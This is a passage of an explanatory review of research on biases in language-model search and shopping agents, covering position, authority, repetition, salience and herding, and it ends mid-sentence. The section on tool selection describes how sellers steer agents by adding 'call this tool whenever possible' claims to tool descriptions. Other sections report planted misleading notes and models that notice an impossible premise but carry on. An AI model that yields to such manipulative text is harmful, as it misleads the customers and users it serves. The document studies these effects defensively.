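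Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, added a reward for finding useful documents. They score a set of documents D by how probable it makes the right answer:

Φ(D) = (1/L) Σ_i log P(y_i | question, D, y_1 … y_{i−1}),

where y_1 to y_L are the tokens of the right answer. The model that calculates the score sees only the question and the documents, so the agent can't raise it by hinting at an answer in its own reasoning. With at most three searches, the credit for search k in their better version is

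U_k = [Φ(D_3) − Φ(D_{k−1})] / 6,

before some adjustments that compare it with other attempts at the same question. D_3 is the set of documents at the end, and D_{k−1} is the set before search k.

Suppose the score is −8 before any search and then −4, −7 and −7 after the three searches. The first search gets (−7 + 8)/6, or about 0.17. The second gets (−7 + 4)/6 = −0.5, because its documents made the right answer less probable. The third gets 0. The formula also credits a search for what it makes possible later. In the supplier's case, finding the registration number would earn credit if the next search used it to find the insolvency filing.

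The method gives no positive credit to a search that returns no new documents, so the agent doesn't benefit from repeating a query. It also uses the same divisor however many searches the agent makes. If it used the average gain per search instead, an agent could score best by stopping after one lucky result. A gain of 3 from one search averages 3, but a second search that finds nothing useful would lower the average to 1.5.

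Wang and colleagues trained two small models and tested them on 51,713 questions from seven collections. Adding the new reward to training that otherwise used only the final-answer reward raised average accuracy from 37.19% to 38.22% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 37.82% to 42.62% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model repeated a query in 23.86% of runs before training, 42.40% after training with only the final-answer reward and 24.84% after training with the new reward. The larger model seldom repeated queries under any method but gained more accuracy, so reduced repetition can't be the main reason for the improvement.

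*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) supports crediting individual searches. Its method treats searches up to the first one that finds the evidence differently from later ones, which may be redundant. Removing that distinction lowered a small model's accuracy by 2.75 points on average, with the largest losses on questions that require several documents.

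These results have limited bearing on early stopping and rank. After training, Wang and colleagues' agents used all three searches on every question, whichever reward they had received, so the experiment can't show whether the new reward teaches an agent when to stop. The researchers also didn't plant misleading documents or change the order of results. The method needs questions with known answers, which are easier to collect for trivia than for contract renewals. Researchers could test whether this training makes agents less dependent on the first result by running Xiao and Yu's swap test on the same agent before and after training.

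## Details that stand out: numbers, wording, authority and repetition

A document can also stand out because of its content. An exact figure, a vivid story, a professor's name or a repeated claim can give evidence more weight even when its rank, date and place in the context stay the same. A tester measures this kind of salience by making a sentence more specific, vivid, numerical, authoritative or repetitive while keeping it in the same place.

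Added detail often adds information, so an agent may reasonably give more weight to "the supplier delivered 98.7% of orders on time" than to "the supplier usually delivers on time". A fair test of salience bias compares versions that mean the same, such as "one order in fifty was late" and "2% of orders were late", or adds a detail that is irrelevant to the decision. In the renewal case, a precise delivery record is poor evidence of whether the supplier is solvent.

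### Numbers that distract from an impossible task

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to drive or walk there to get a car washed. Gemini and DeepSeek both recommended walking because the distance was short, although the car has to be at the car wash. The researchers call this salience bias, meaning that a stated detail outweighs an unstated requirement of the task.

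The SaliTrap benchmark contains 1,145 requests, each built around something impossible. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kg of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. Another user plans to study the day after tomorrow to raise the mark on an exam that has already been graded. A third wants to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens. The requests contain six distracting numbers on average. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go on to produce the plan or calculation.

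Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, eight models passed less than 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 passed 8.8%.

These rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept requests that a model had failed. One of four strong models attempted each draft. If it spotted the problem, software rewrote the request to hide the problem better. The software then kept up to five versions of each idea, favouring those that caused the worst failures. All four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were also among the 12 tested at the end, so the selection worked against them in particular.

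Models did worse on requests with more numbers, in all four of the benchmark's categories. Wu, Xue and colleagues describe this with a formula for the probability p that a model recognises the problem:

p / (1 − p) = exp(μ − λ_1 − … − λ_m),

where μ is the strength of the evidence for the problem and λ_j is the distracting effect of the j-th number. If μ is 1 and every λ is 0.2, the probability falls from 73% with no numbers to 45% with six. But the formula assumes that a number can never help, so it builds in the decline. The data are also only a trend across different requests, and those with more numbers may be harder for other reasons. A paired comparison would take the funnel request and remove the worker's walking speed, then the price per trip, and so on.

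### Noticing a problem and carrying on

In many answers, the model mentioned the problem and then completed the task anyway. The paper reports that GLM-5.1 did this in 86.2% of the cases where it noticed the problem, but that percentage leaves out every answer in which the model noticed and stopped. The last column of the table includes those answers. It gives a range because the model sometimes noticed the problem only after starting the calculation, and the lower figure counts these answers too.

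| Model | Noticed and stopped | Noticed and carried on | Published index | Carried on, of all that noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 17–20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 68.2% | 28–32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 48.0% | 28–40% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 81.8% | 56–64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 86.2% | 56–62% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 noticed the problem about equally often and differed mainly in what they did next. The user explicitly asks for a calculation, so a model that carries on may be doing as asked as much as being drawn in by the numbers. An answer that warns about the leaking funnel before scheduling the trips is also less harmful than one that never mentions it.

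The researchers then retested four of the models on cases where they had noticed the problem and carried on. When asked only whether the key action was possible, without the task or its numbers, the models answered correctly in 90–97% of cases. When given the original request and a hint that its premise might be impossible, three models corrected themselves in 90–99% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60%. Wu, Xue and colleagues conclude that the task framing suppresses knowledge the models have. However, they ran these tests only on cases where the models had already shown this knowledge by mentioning the problem.

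Their experiment with simple prompts is better evidence about those answers. One prompt told the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible, and to stop if they didn't. This raised the pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of answers in which the model just went ahead fell from 27.1% to 0.4% and from 43.0% to 5.0%, respectively. So these models could usually detect the problem when told to look for it. A stricter prompt required the model to begin with a one-sentence verdict on feasibility. It helped less, with pass rates of 43.8% and 32.1%.

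The prompts may also make models reject requests that are possible. SaliTrap can't measure this because all of its requests are impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. A fair test would include similar requests that are possible, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, and count how often the model rejects them.

SaliTrap involves no searching or documents, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. But the models had everything they needed in one short message, so poor retrieval and long contexts can't explain their failures. An agent that reads dozens of pages sees many more numbers and could make the same kind of error. It might calculate how much the company would save from the supplier's 8% discount without asking whether the supplier will stay in business long enough to deliver.

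### What makes a document persuasive

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which features of a web page sway a model when pages disagree. They collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find passages supporting "yes" and "no". A model then saw one passage from each side and had to answer using only those two. The win rate of a "yes" passage is

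WR = share of pairings in which the model answers "yes",

and the win rate of a "no" passage works the same way. Each passage met at least five opponents, in both orders, so that position wouldn't favour either side. If a passage met five opponents and the model agreed with it in seven of the ten resulting trials, its win rate would be 70%.

The researchers then edited the "yes" passages and compared the change in win rate with the effect of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no benefit or lowered the win rate. Adding a line saying the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. A model's ratings of how convincing the passages were had little relation to the win rates, so they didn't reveal these preferences.

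It makes sense to look for relevance, but a line that only states the topic adds no evidence. The insolvency filing ranks below the reviews in the search results because it doesn't resemble a query about reliability. The result suggests that, for the same reason, the agent might also find the filing less persuasive after reading both.

The five models in this study date from 2023, and the passages came without addresses or dates, so the models had few clues to who had published them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the influence of a named source directly. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, organisation or other subject, identical except for one value, such as a date of birth. They measured

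SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources),

where A is the value in one of the tables. If a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when A comes from a government agency and the other value from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 points.

Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. These findings are compatible with Wan and colleagues' results, because real web passages differ in many ways, while these tables gave the models almost nothing to choose by except the source. Authority may therefore work partly as a tie-breaker, as search rank seems to. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* also found that agents adopted false conclusions more often when they came from more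 authoritative institutions.

It is reasonable to trust a civil registry over an anonymous account for a date of birth, but trusting signs of authority becomes a weakness when anyone can add them, as a seller might add a badge to a product listing. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B questions that it reliably answered correctly, along with a short note recommending a wrong answer. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by 10–27 points. Stating the answer flatly instead of tentatively had an effect in the same range. The error rates for notes attributed to the professor and the organiser differed by less than 2 points.

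Ni also found that the effect of position depends on what the note contains. A note that only named the wrong answer did the most harm when it came just before the model's reply, where the error rate was 21.7%, compared with 10.9% when it was in the instructions at the start. When a persuasive false argument followed the note, the pattern reversed, and the error rate was 67.2% with both just before the question and 40.4% with both after the answer options. So there may be no single position in the context where misleading text does the least harm.

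Ni tested only one model, with its long reasoning switched off, and models differ greatly. In a study Ni cites, a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Models also mention signs of authority when they explain their choices. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) examined how eight models justified recommending papers. Of the models' references to signs of authority, 38.3% concerned citations, 27.7% impact, 14.3% recency and 13.1% the author's prestige. These figures describe stated reasons, which may differ from a model's actual reasons for choosing a paper.

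Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) use "authority bias" in a different sense in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, where the authority is the user rather than an expert or institution named in a document. They found that six widely used models tended to favour a claim in the user's prompt over conflicting information retrieved from a database, even when the user was wrong. This effect may be a form of sycophancy. They report that the bias decreased when the system found the conflicting sentences, assessed their credibility and added the result to the query.

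### Repetition

A second copy of the same text is not good evidence, though a second independent source can be. Schuster and colleagues tested both by giving models a government agency's table and a conflicting claim from social media. The table below shows how far, on average, the models moved towards the claim when it was repeated or when another user also made it.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift (points) |
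|---|---|
| Twice, from the same user | 30.0 |
| Twice, from two different users | 33.9 |
| Once, with two users named as sources | 6.2 |

Repeating a claim's text affected the models strongly, while adding a second source had only a weak effect. In both versions with repeated text, all the models switched to preferring the social media claim over the government's. When the text appeared once, they still preferred the government's claim, even if the social media claim was attributed to two users.

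Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. The researchers got better results by training a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and also instructing it to consider the sources. In a test that set a government source against repeated text with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, and the model kept most of its preference for the government source.

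*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) studied how one model persuades another, using messages of fixed length that were mostly meaningless padding. Repeating the conclusion a few times made the message much more persuasive, and further repetitions added little.

An agent's search results often contain many copies of one claim, because sites republish press releases and quote each other. Software could remove exact duplicates before the model reads them, but it is harder to recognise that ten differently worded articles all rely on one press release.

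### When a document contradicts what the model knows

Models often repeat a false answer from a document even when they could answer correctly without it. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, with documents in which they had changed the answer. They multiplied some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10. When a model could answer correctly on its own but the document was wrong, Claude Opus gave the document's answer in 31% of cases and GPT-3.5 did so in 63%, with the other four models in between.

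Ignoring documents would also discard useful corrections. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models followed the document in 79–90% of cases. They could distinguish false documents from correct ones to some extent, since they followed a false document less often when its answer was further from the truth or when they had been more confident in their own answer. Wu, Wu and Zou improved accuracy by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to its answers with and without the document, and keeping the answer without the document if its probability was higher.

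Studies of such conflicts differ widely on how often models follow the text over their memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the text, with a later one in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence. A passage with one altered name may contradict itself, while a passage written to support a false answer is coherent. Such passages can mislead more capable models too. In an experiment the paper cites, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% on tasks that relied on its own knowledge to 33.7% when a plausible document contradicted that knowledge.

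*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It paired professional-level questions in health, psychology and economics, which all five models could answer, with a realistic document arguing for a wrong option. The models followed the false document in most cases. They resisted more often only on FaithEval, an older test with much more obvious false claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge more than the other three.

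Only about a third of the answers mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a user who sees only the answer would sometimes miss it. Models that warned the user were much more likely to keep the right answer, although Gemini and Qwen sometimes warned the user but still followed the document. This resembles the gap between noticing and acting in SaliTrap.

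The researchers also put the documents into realistic writing tasks, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. Format had less effect than plausibility. Most models were about as willing to do the task when the same claim was presented as a scientific article as when it was presented as a social media post, but Claude Sonnet 5 was more cautious with the article.

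Even a model that resists false claims about well-known facts may lack that protection in the renewal case, because it probably learned little about one small supplier in training. It would have to judge the documents by comparing them with one another.

### Large test batteries and the effect of model size

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, used short written scenarios to test 45 models on eight biases, and collected more than 2.8 million responses. In one kind of availability scenario, the user has just heard about a plane crash or a frightening flight and has to decide whether to fly. Advising the user to drive counts as biased, because flying is safer.

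The average share of biased answers across the eight biases ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The paper presents this 39.5-point difference as the amount by which greater size can reduce bias, but the two models also differ in developer and training. Comparing models from one family gives a better idea of the effect of size.

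| Qwen2.5 model (billions of parameters) | Biased answers, availability | Biased answers, all eight biases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 57.3% |
| 1.5 | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| 3 | 31.8% | 40.5% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 38.9% |
| 14 | 7.1% | 33.7% |
| 32 | 4.8% | 30.6% |
| 72 | 2.0% | 30.6% |

Availability bias almost disappeared in the largest model, but the average over all eight biases stopped improving beyond 32 billion parameters. The smallest model's score may understate its bias, because the researchers counted irrelevant answers as unbiased. Across all models, biased answers to the availability vignettes fell from 27.8% with minimal prompts to 12.9% with prompts that set out the steps and described a good answer.

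Huang and colleagues tried to correct biases inside the network instead. They showed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it, and recorded the lists of numbers that the network computed for each. The average difference between the two gives a direction v. While the model answers a new question, they replace its internal numbers h with

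h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the correction. This lowered their bias scores by 26–32%. However, random directions worked nearly as well, with the learned ones reducing bias by only 1.6% more, so the method may owe little to having found the source of the bias. The strongest corrections also lowered Qwen's performance on other tasks by up to 19 points. The effect of an ordinary instruction to avoid bias depended on the task. It greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first answer to multiple-choice opinion questions, but it made almost no difference when they compared pairs of options, and it made errors of judgment such as anchoring slightly worse.

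### Whether a vignette measures availability in a search

The plane-crash vignette tests whether a striking story overrides familiar statistics. The vignette supplies the vivid example, and the model already has the fact that should outweigh it, because the safety of flying is common knowledge and a textbook illustration of the availability heuristic. In the terms used for agents, this is closer to a test of salience than of availability, so a model that passes hasn't necessarily shown that it can search well.

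In a search, the decisive fact may be missing from both the model's memory and the first page of results. The agent then has to detect the gap, change its search terms, open an unpromising page and give it enough weight. A vignette tests at most the last of these steps. GPT-4.1 gave a biased answer to only 3.7% of Knipper and colleagues' availability vignettes, yet in *ScholarCatalyst* it recovered very few of the useful papers that the first ranking had missed. A good vignette score therefore doesn't guarantee a good search, though the two abilities may still be related, since finding research papers is hard for other reasons too.

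Researchers could check the connection by giving the same models both the vignettes and a search test such as Xiao and Yu's. If the models least affected by the plane crashes in the vignettes were also least affected by the order of results, the vignettes would be an easy way to screen agents. Huang and colleagues' CogBias benchmark can't be used for this check because it leaves out the availability heuristic.

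## Choosing from a list: products, offers and tools

Suppose the company drops its supplier and asks the agent to pick a new one from a list of eight. Several may be equally good, and sensible buyers could disagree about the rest. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes the same situation for software tools. When every tool on offer is acceptable, researchers can still study why a model picks one over another. Since testers can't count errors here, they shuffle the list many times and check whether an option's position affects how often the agent picks it.

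### Eight products in a grid

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. Each page shows eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. An agent looks at a screenshot and buys one item for a customer with no particular requirements. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories. They shuffled the positions, so better products can't explain a preference for the top row. They also varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random.

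They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product j a score U_j, the weighted sum of its features. The probability that the agent chooses it is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k).

A feature with weight β multiplies a product's odds of selection by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, placement in the top row had a weight of 1.224, so it multiplied the odds by about 3.4. The table converts the other weights in the same way.

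| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, compared with bottom | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| First column, compared with fourth | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Second column, compared with fourth | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Third column, compared with fourth | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| "Sponsored" tag | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 |

If all eight products were identical, an agent that ignored position would choose each one 12.5% of the time. According to the fitted model, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row 27% of the time. GPT-4.1 would favour the top left corner, so no single position is best for every agent.

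The "Overall Pick" tag would raise a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. The tag carried no information in this experiment, though trusting a shop's endorsement can be reasonable if the shop bases it on sales or returns. The "Sponsored" tag slightly lowered the odds of selection, but a seller could still gain by paying for an advertisement that moves its product to the top row.

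These preferences can change without warning. During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview slightly favoured the bottom row, and being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 0.93. In the official release, it multiplied them by 1.8. Some products gained or lost about a quarter of all sales in their category, although the products themselves had not changed.

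The position effects persisted when the models received the products as a plain data list without images, so the screenshots weren't the cause. Compared with last place, first place multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 7.5 for Claude and 2.9 for GPT-4.1. Gemini did not clearly favour first place, but third place roughly doubled a product's odds.

Telling the agents to ignore position helped only a little. On the web page, the top row's effect fell from 3.5 to 2.8 for Claude, from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.9 to 1.5 for Gemini. (The starting figures come from a second round of tests and differ slightly from those in the table.) The researchers say the changes for Claude and GPT-4.1 were not statistically significant, but their standard errors suggest that Claude's drop was real.

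Adding that the user was price-sensitive made more difference. The weights show this if one converts position into money. The price increase that would exactly cancel the benefit of the top row is

exp(β_row / |β_price|) − 1.

With the original prompt, a product in the top row could cost 113% more with Claude and 91% more with GPT-4.1 and sell equally well. With the price-sensitive prompt, those figures fell to 11% and 7%. A user who tells the agent what matters to them may therefore lose less money to position bias than one who warns the agent about it.

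All three models date from 2025, so the sizes of these effects are poor guides to current agents. However, Xiao and Yu's fact-finding tests show that the order of a list still affects several 2026 models.

### When breaking a tie costs something

One could argue that choosing by position is harmless when the options are equally good, since agents have to break ties somehow. It harms the customer only when position outweighs a real difference between the options.

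Allouah and colleagues tested whether agents notice small differences by showing them eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. The table shows how often the agents failed to choose that one. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

| Model | 1% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
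| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer models nearly always chose the cheaper product, though Claude Sonnet 4 often failed to choose the better-rated one. These failures may not be due to position, because some agents did not detect the difference, and others treated a lower price as a display error or chose the "standard" price. To show that position was responsible, a tester would have to check whether the wrong choices were mostly in the positions the agents favoured.

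These results seem to conflict with the idea that Claude Sonnet 4 would accept double the price for a product in the top row. When one of eight identical products was discounted by 10%, Claude chose it every time, whereas the weights from the main experiment imply that the discount would raise its average chance of selection only from 12.5% to about 14%. Those weights come from pages where products differed in brand, price, rating and reviews at the same time. Position apparently has little influence when one option is plainly better and much more when the agent has to weigh several differences against each other. The options in such a choice may seem equally good to a person but still differ in ways that matter to the customer.

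Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the trade-off directly. They showed models two headphones or coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and gave one of them an advantage, such as a sentence calling it a best-seller. They then raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of choices it wins when it costs g percent more, the value of the advantage is the smallest g for which

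S(g) ≤ ½.

Measuring a cue by the price difference it can outweigh separates cues that look equally strong when prices are equal. At equal prices, options with any one of six cues were chosen at least 95% of the time, but the cues' worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. The option listed first also won nearly every time at equal prices, but first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price to models that were sensitive to price and more than 80% to models that gave price little weight. On a $100 product, the first group could overpay by at most about $3, and the second by more than $80.

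The tie-breaking defence therefore holds for some models and fails for others, and a test with equal options can't show which. If the tester alternates the order of two products and averages the results, an agent that always picks the first option will choose each product exactly half the time and appear indifferent. Buecheler and colleagues used several older models, including GPT-4o, so their figures are weak evidence about today's shopping agents.

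### Accepting the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market from Microsoft in which agents representing customers search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay for one. In one of two tests of order, the researchers listed three identical businesses in search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the third in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

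The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. Agents accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never accepted a later one. GPT-4.1 was the least affected, but among contractors it still accepted the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. An agent can therefore choose evenly across the positions in a list and still favour whichever business replies fastest.

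If the offers were equally good, accepting the first cost the customer nothing and saved time, but waiting is valuable when offers differ. Suppose a company's agent asks three suppliers for quotes, and each price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 and $120. The first quote averages $100 and the lowest of the three averages $90, so waiting for all three saves $10 on average. The company should wait if the delay costs it less than that.

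A further experiment gives indirect evidence of harm. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase by

U = V × F − P,

where V is the value to the customer of getting everything requested, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They then gave agents longer lists of search results. Compared with a list of three, a list of 100 lowered the total score by 4.3% for GPT-4o. With longer lists, scores also fell by 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them. But most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so they may simply have chosen the wrong ones to contact.

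When the software instead supplied only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible score. This fits the view that a bias toward early offers does little harm when all the candidates are good. Software could also hold offers until a deadline and then show them together in random order, although some of the position effects found in ACES would probably remain.

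### Choosing between equivalent tools

Agents also choose between tools, and several companies may offer tools that do the same job. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools with the same description. It used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. It used at least one correctly in 81.0% of cases, so the second was the only one it used correctly in just 0.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second correctly.

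A seller can overcome a poor position in the list by changing the description. The researchers added a sentence to one tool's description saying that it was the most effective function for the purpose and should be called whenever possible. Across both orders, GPT-4.1 then used that tool about 7.5 times as often as an identical one without the sentence. Combining several such edits raised the ratio above 11. Describing a tool as "actively maintained" made GPT-4.1 use it 4.3 times as often as the other, and Qwen 1.8 times as often.

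Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, compared preferences for particular tools with preferences for places in the list. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, for tasks such as weather forecasting and translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Seven models answered every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once. If P_i is the share of choices that went to tool i out of K tools, the bias towards particular tools is

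δ = ½ Σ_i |P_i − 1/K|.

This is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. The same formula measures position bias when applied to positions instead of tools. A model that always chose the first of five tools would score 0.8 for position and 0 for tools.

| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
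| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Position mattered most in groups where no tool was a clear favourite, as expected if models use position to break ties. But the measure itself produces part of this pattern. The rotation puts each tool in each position once, so a model that always chooses the same tool must choose every position equally often.

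The best predictor of whether a tool was chosen was how closely its description resembled the request. Familiarity from training can also affect the choice. When Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model on about 3.5 million tokens filled with details of one rarely chosen tool, its share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Reordering the list would not remove this form of availability bias.

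The proposed remedy takes the final choice away from the agent. A small model first lists the tools that can do the task, and software picks one of them at random. In tests, 99.6% of the tools the small model listed were suitable, and it listed 88.6% of all the suitable ones. For GPT-4.1 mini, the choices became much more even.

Ties have to be broken somehow, and random choice does so without favouring any seller. This matters to sellers even when it makes no difference to the customer, because a company with an equally good tool would otherwise lose most of its business to whichever tool was listed first. But the filter checks only whether a tool can do the job, so software choosing at random could pick a forecasting service that is slower or costs twice as much as another. The software should compare cost and reliability first and randomise only among the tools that remain equal.

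### How popularity feeds on itself

A small accident of order can have lasting effects if later agents see what earlier ones chose. Suppose two tools are equally good, and each new agent picks a tool with probability

(its earlier uses + 1) / (all earlier uses + 2).

Either tool is equally likely to be chosen first, but the one chosen then has a two-thirds chance of being chosen next. Over time, each tool's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Two marketplaces offering the same two tools could therefore end up with different favourites.

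*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* tested this kind of feedback with 13 models and 48 newly written songs. Each agent received an age, a country and a taste in music, chose four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one version, 1,440 agents chose independently. In the others, groups of 720 acted one after another and saw how many recommendations each song already had. The titles were listed either in random order or with the most popular first. The researchers ran eight groups with each ordering for every model and compared the results with a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download.

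The next table covers the version that listed popular songs first. The middle column shows how well the choices of the first 30 agents matched those of all later agents, and the last column shows how well a song's popularity matched its popularity among agents who chose independently. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | First 30 and later choices | Popularity and independent choices |
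|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.12 |

In the two weakest models, the first 30 agents' choices almost entirely determined which songs became popular, and the songs' own appeal hardly mattered. More capable models stayed much closer to their independent choices, but even they did not reliably correct an early mistake. In 15 of the 16 human groups, popularity moved closer to independent taste in the second half. Among the models, the changes went in both directions and averaged about zero when popular songs came first.

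List position explains little of the effect of popularity counts. Without the counts, most models had little position bias, and less than people did, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured early titles. Position can't be the whole explanation even for those two, because the counts also changed the models' choices when the order was random. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and chose how many to sample.

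Choosing the popular option makes sense when earlier choosers knew something that a later one doesn't. Popularity is much less informative when every agent runs on the same model and has mostly copied earlier agents. Tool marketplaces that display usage counts could have this problem. If GPT-4.1 agents use whichever of two identical tools is listed first, that tool will soon have the higher count, and later agents may prefer it for that reason even after the order changes.

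## The reader's limited attention and what the agent puts first

An agent's advice usually goes to someone with little time to examine it. Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). An agent can save a manager from reading fifty reviews, but the manager still has to decide how much of the agent's report to read and whether to check any of it.

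Leaving information unread can be sensible, and economists call this rational inattention when reading it would take more effort than the expected benefit justifies. Suppose the agent recommends renewing the supplier's contract. If the manager sees almost no chance that a check would reveal an insolvency the agent didn't mention, the manager is right not to check, given that belief. But the manager has to estimate that chance without having looked, and too much trust in the agent can make skipping an important check seem reasonable. The chance also depends on the source, so the court register may be worth checking even if the linked reviews are not.

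### What a summary changes

A summary can change the impression a text gives even when every statement in the summary is true. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases on average. Across the four models, the share ranged from 14.5% to 34.5% for the reviews and from 21.9% to 26.2% for the interviews.

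Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and the most common one in the reviews was from positive to neutral. No model turned positive into negative, or the reverse, in more than about 4% of its summaries of either kind of text. A changed label also doesn't always mean that the summary is distorted. In one example, a customer praises a tablet, complains about its storage and decides to return it. The review was labeled neutral. The summary, which gives more space to the complaints and ends with the return, was labeled negative, though some readers would call it fair.

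To find out whether summaries favoured the beginning of a text, the researchers divided each original into three equal parts and used embeddings to measure how similar the summary was to each part. They counted a summary as biased if

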